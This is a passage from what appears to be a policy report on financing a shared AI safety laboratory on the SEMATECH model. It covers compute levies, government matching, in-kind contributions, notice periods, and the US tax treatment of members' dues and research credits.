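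Such a levy needs a statute. Thomas designed it for a standards body, so Congress would have to set aside part of the money for research. The statute would also have to cover computers that a company owns and uses itself. Otherwise OpenAI would pay the levy when it rented computers, but Google could train Gemini on its own machines without paying. A hospital that rents computers to run a small diagnostic model would help pay for research on dangers it did nothing to create, although at 0.1% it would pay only $1,000 on a $1 million bill.

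### Government matching

A government can make payment more attractive by adding its own money, as the US government did at SEMATECH. In the four-lab example, if the government matches each dollar, a lab that pays alone gets back 80 cents per dollar instead of 40. It still loses money, but two labs are now enough to make a joint project worthwhile. If each pays $1, the match raises the total to $4, and each lab gains 60 cents after its own payment. For a lab to break even alone, the government would have to add $1.50 per dollar.

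Requiring members to match government funding also tests their interest. Webre argues that SEMATECH's equal split between government and industry showed that the industry was serious, and that firms are unlikely to choose irrelevant research when their own money is at stake. The government can enforce the match by withholding its half when members fall behind on their payments.

Whether labs need public money depends on why they would join. If the joint body mainly saves them from duplicating work, as Irwin and Klenow thought SEMATECH did for its members, they already have a reason to pay. AI labs may well share the cost of routine tests without public money, but the case for it is stronger for research that protects people outside the labs and saves the labs nothing.

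### Researchers, computers and models

Labs may want to pay partly in kind, and cash cannot replace some of these contributions. Under a contract, it is easy to count what labs deliver but harder to assess its quality.

| Contribution | What a contract can measure | What it can hardly measure |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Number, length of stay, seniority and field | Whether the lab sent its best people, and how openly they share ideas |
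| Computing power | Type of chip, hours, reliability and place in the queue | Whether the owner learns anything from watching the work |
| Access to models | Which versions, how soon after training, and what the scientists may examine | Whether the lab has kept back a more worrying version |

Webre notes that firms in joint ventures often hold back the right staff or technology for fear of losing their advantage. SEMATECH largely avoided the staffing problem. According to CSIS, its chief executives cajoled members into sending talented engineers, and the firms wanted a full return on their dues. A firm that had already paid $15 million had a reason to send someone who could bring the technology back to it. But several engineers arrived with pet projects from their employers that had little to do with SEMATECH's plans, and SEMATECH had to create an investment council to control how managers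 awarded contracts. A researcher on loan from an AI lab might similarly favour the lab's own approach to safety.

The founders could agree on a cash value for each contribution and credit that value against a lab's dues only after the research body's director accepts the contribution. If a year of a senior researcher's time counts for $2 million and the director rejects the candidate, the lab must find an acceptable replacement or pay the $2 million. Delaware's LLC law has a similar default rule, which lets the company demand cash in place of property or services that an owner promised but didn't deliver.

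That rule should not apply to access to models, because a member with an embarrassing model might gladly pay $20 million to keep the scientists away from it. The contract should instead let the joint laboratory ask a court to order access, and suspend the member's votes in the meantime. To make it harder to hold back a version, each member could give the director a complete list of the versions it had trained, signed by a senior executive, and let the scientists choose which to study. An executive could still leave one out, but would then have signed a false statement that a departing employee might expose.

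### Minimum terms and notice

A lab's promise to pay is weak if it can leave at any time. The founders can require a minimum term, such as the three years of financial support that the Frontier Model Forum asks of new members, or a notice period, or both. SEMATECH required two years' notice, so a firm's departure did not immediately reduce its budget. If a lab paying $120 million a year gave the same notice, the research body could still count on $240 million while it looked for a replacement or ended its leases.

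A notice period also protects research that members find awkward, because a lab that resigned over a paper about its model would still have to fund the same scientists' work for two more years. But a firm can give notice as a precaution. Irwin and Klenow cite 1994 press reports that AT&T had notified SEMATECH of its option to leave in two years. AI labs could use such a notice to bargain for changes in the research programme, and the founders might discourage this by suspending a lab's vote on new projects once it gave notice.

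If members commit for a single five-year term, they all decide whether to renew at the same time, and staff start looking for other jobs in the fourth year. Under a rolling commitment, members add another year each January, so the research body then knows its income for the next three years. The notice period for leaving should be at least as long as the research body's longest large contract, or the body could still owe rent after every member has left.

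A member that runs short of money may be unable to pay, even if its promise is binding. Semiconductor Digest reported that the Korean chipmakers Samsung and LG left a programme related to SEMATECH in the late 1990s because they were short of money. A young AI lab could run out of cash faster than either. The research body can protect itself by asking each lab to deposit a year's payment in advance, or to provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the lab doesn't.

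Members are more willing to stay when they can see what they are getting. Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million for about $17 million a year, according to a press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. Safety research will seldom produce such figures, since its best result may be preventing an accident. Long terms and notice periods therefore matter more for a safety laboratory than they did for SEMATECH.

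### How does US tax law treat the payments?

Members of an industry association cannot deduct as a business expense the part of their dues that the association spends on lobbying. SEMI's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that members may deduct 70% of their dues, and lobbying presumably accounts for the rest. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable lab paying $10 million in dues would save $2.1 million if it could deduct everything, and $1.47 million if it could deduct 70%. This gives the founders a small tax reason to leave lobbying to a separate organization, though the better reason is that the research body's findings would be more credible.

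Since the start of 2026, a corporation that gives to a 501(c)(3) body can deduct its charitable gifts only to the extent that they exceed 1% of its taxable income, and only up to 10%. A lab with taxable income of $10 billion would get no deduction for its first $100 million of gifts. The lab may be able to deduct the payment as a business expense instead if it expects a comparable benefit in return, such as research it can use. Shares in a jointly owned corporation are an investment, so a lab can't deduct their price when it buys them.

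Section 41 of the tax code provides the research tax credit. Congress created the special rule for research consortia in 1996 and last amended the section in July 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Credit for increasing research activities*. The 2026 text in PolicyRisk's *§41 Credit for Increasing Research Activities* still sets the rates at 75% for payments to a qualifying consortium and 65% for most other contract research.

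Those rates determine only how much spending counts toward the credit, which is much smaller. Under the simpler of the two main methods, a firm receives 14% of the amount by which its qualifying research expenses exceed half of their average over the previous three years. A new payment of $10 million to a consortium adds $7.5 million to those expenses, so it adds $1.05 million to the credit in the first year, compared with $910,000 for the same payment to an ordinary contractor. If the lab pays $10 million every year, its average rises too, and from the fourth year the consortium payment adds only $525,000 a year, which is $70,000 more than a contractor payment would add.

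Some safety research would not qualify. The work must take place in the United States and aim to discover technological information for a new or improved product or process of the paying firm. Work on a better monitoring system for a lab's next model could qualify. Routine quality checks, social science research and most work on a product already in commercial production do not. A study of how released models affect their users could fail for more than one reason.

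The code also favours certain ways of paying. A separate credit for basic research covers only cash payments under a written agreement, so a lab that donated computing time could not claim it. Wages count in full when a firm's own employees do qualifying research for the firm. A lab that lent a scientist to the consortium and kept paying their salary might be able to count the full salary, but not if the consortium reimbursed the lab, as SEMATECH did for its members.

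Congress has been more generous to energy research. Firms that pay a qualifying energy research consortium receive a tax credit of 20% of the whole amount, with no subtraction for past spending. If Congress extended that rule to AI safety, a lab that paid $10 million a year would receive a $2 million credit each year. A lab with no taxable profit would gain nothing immediately from the credit or the deductions, but it could usually carry them forward to a year when it owed tax.
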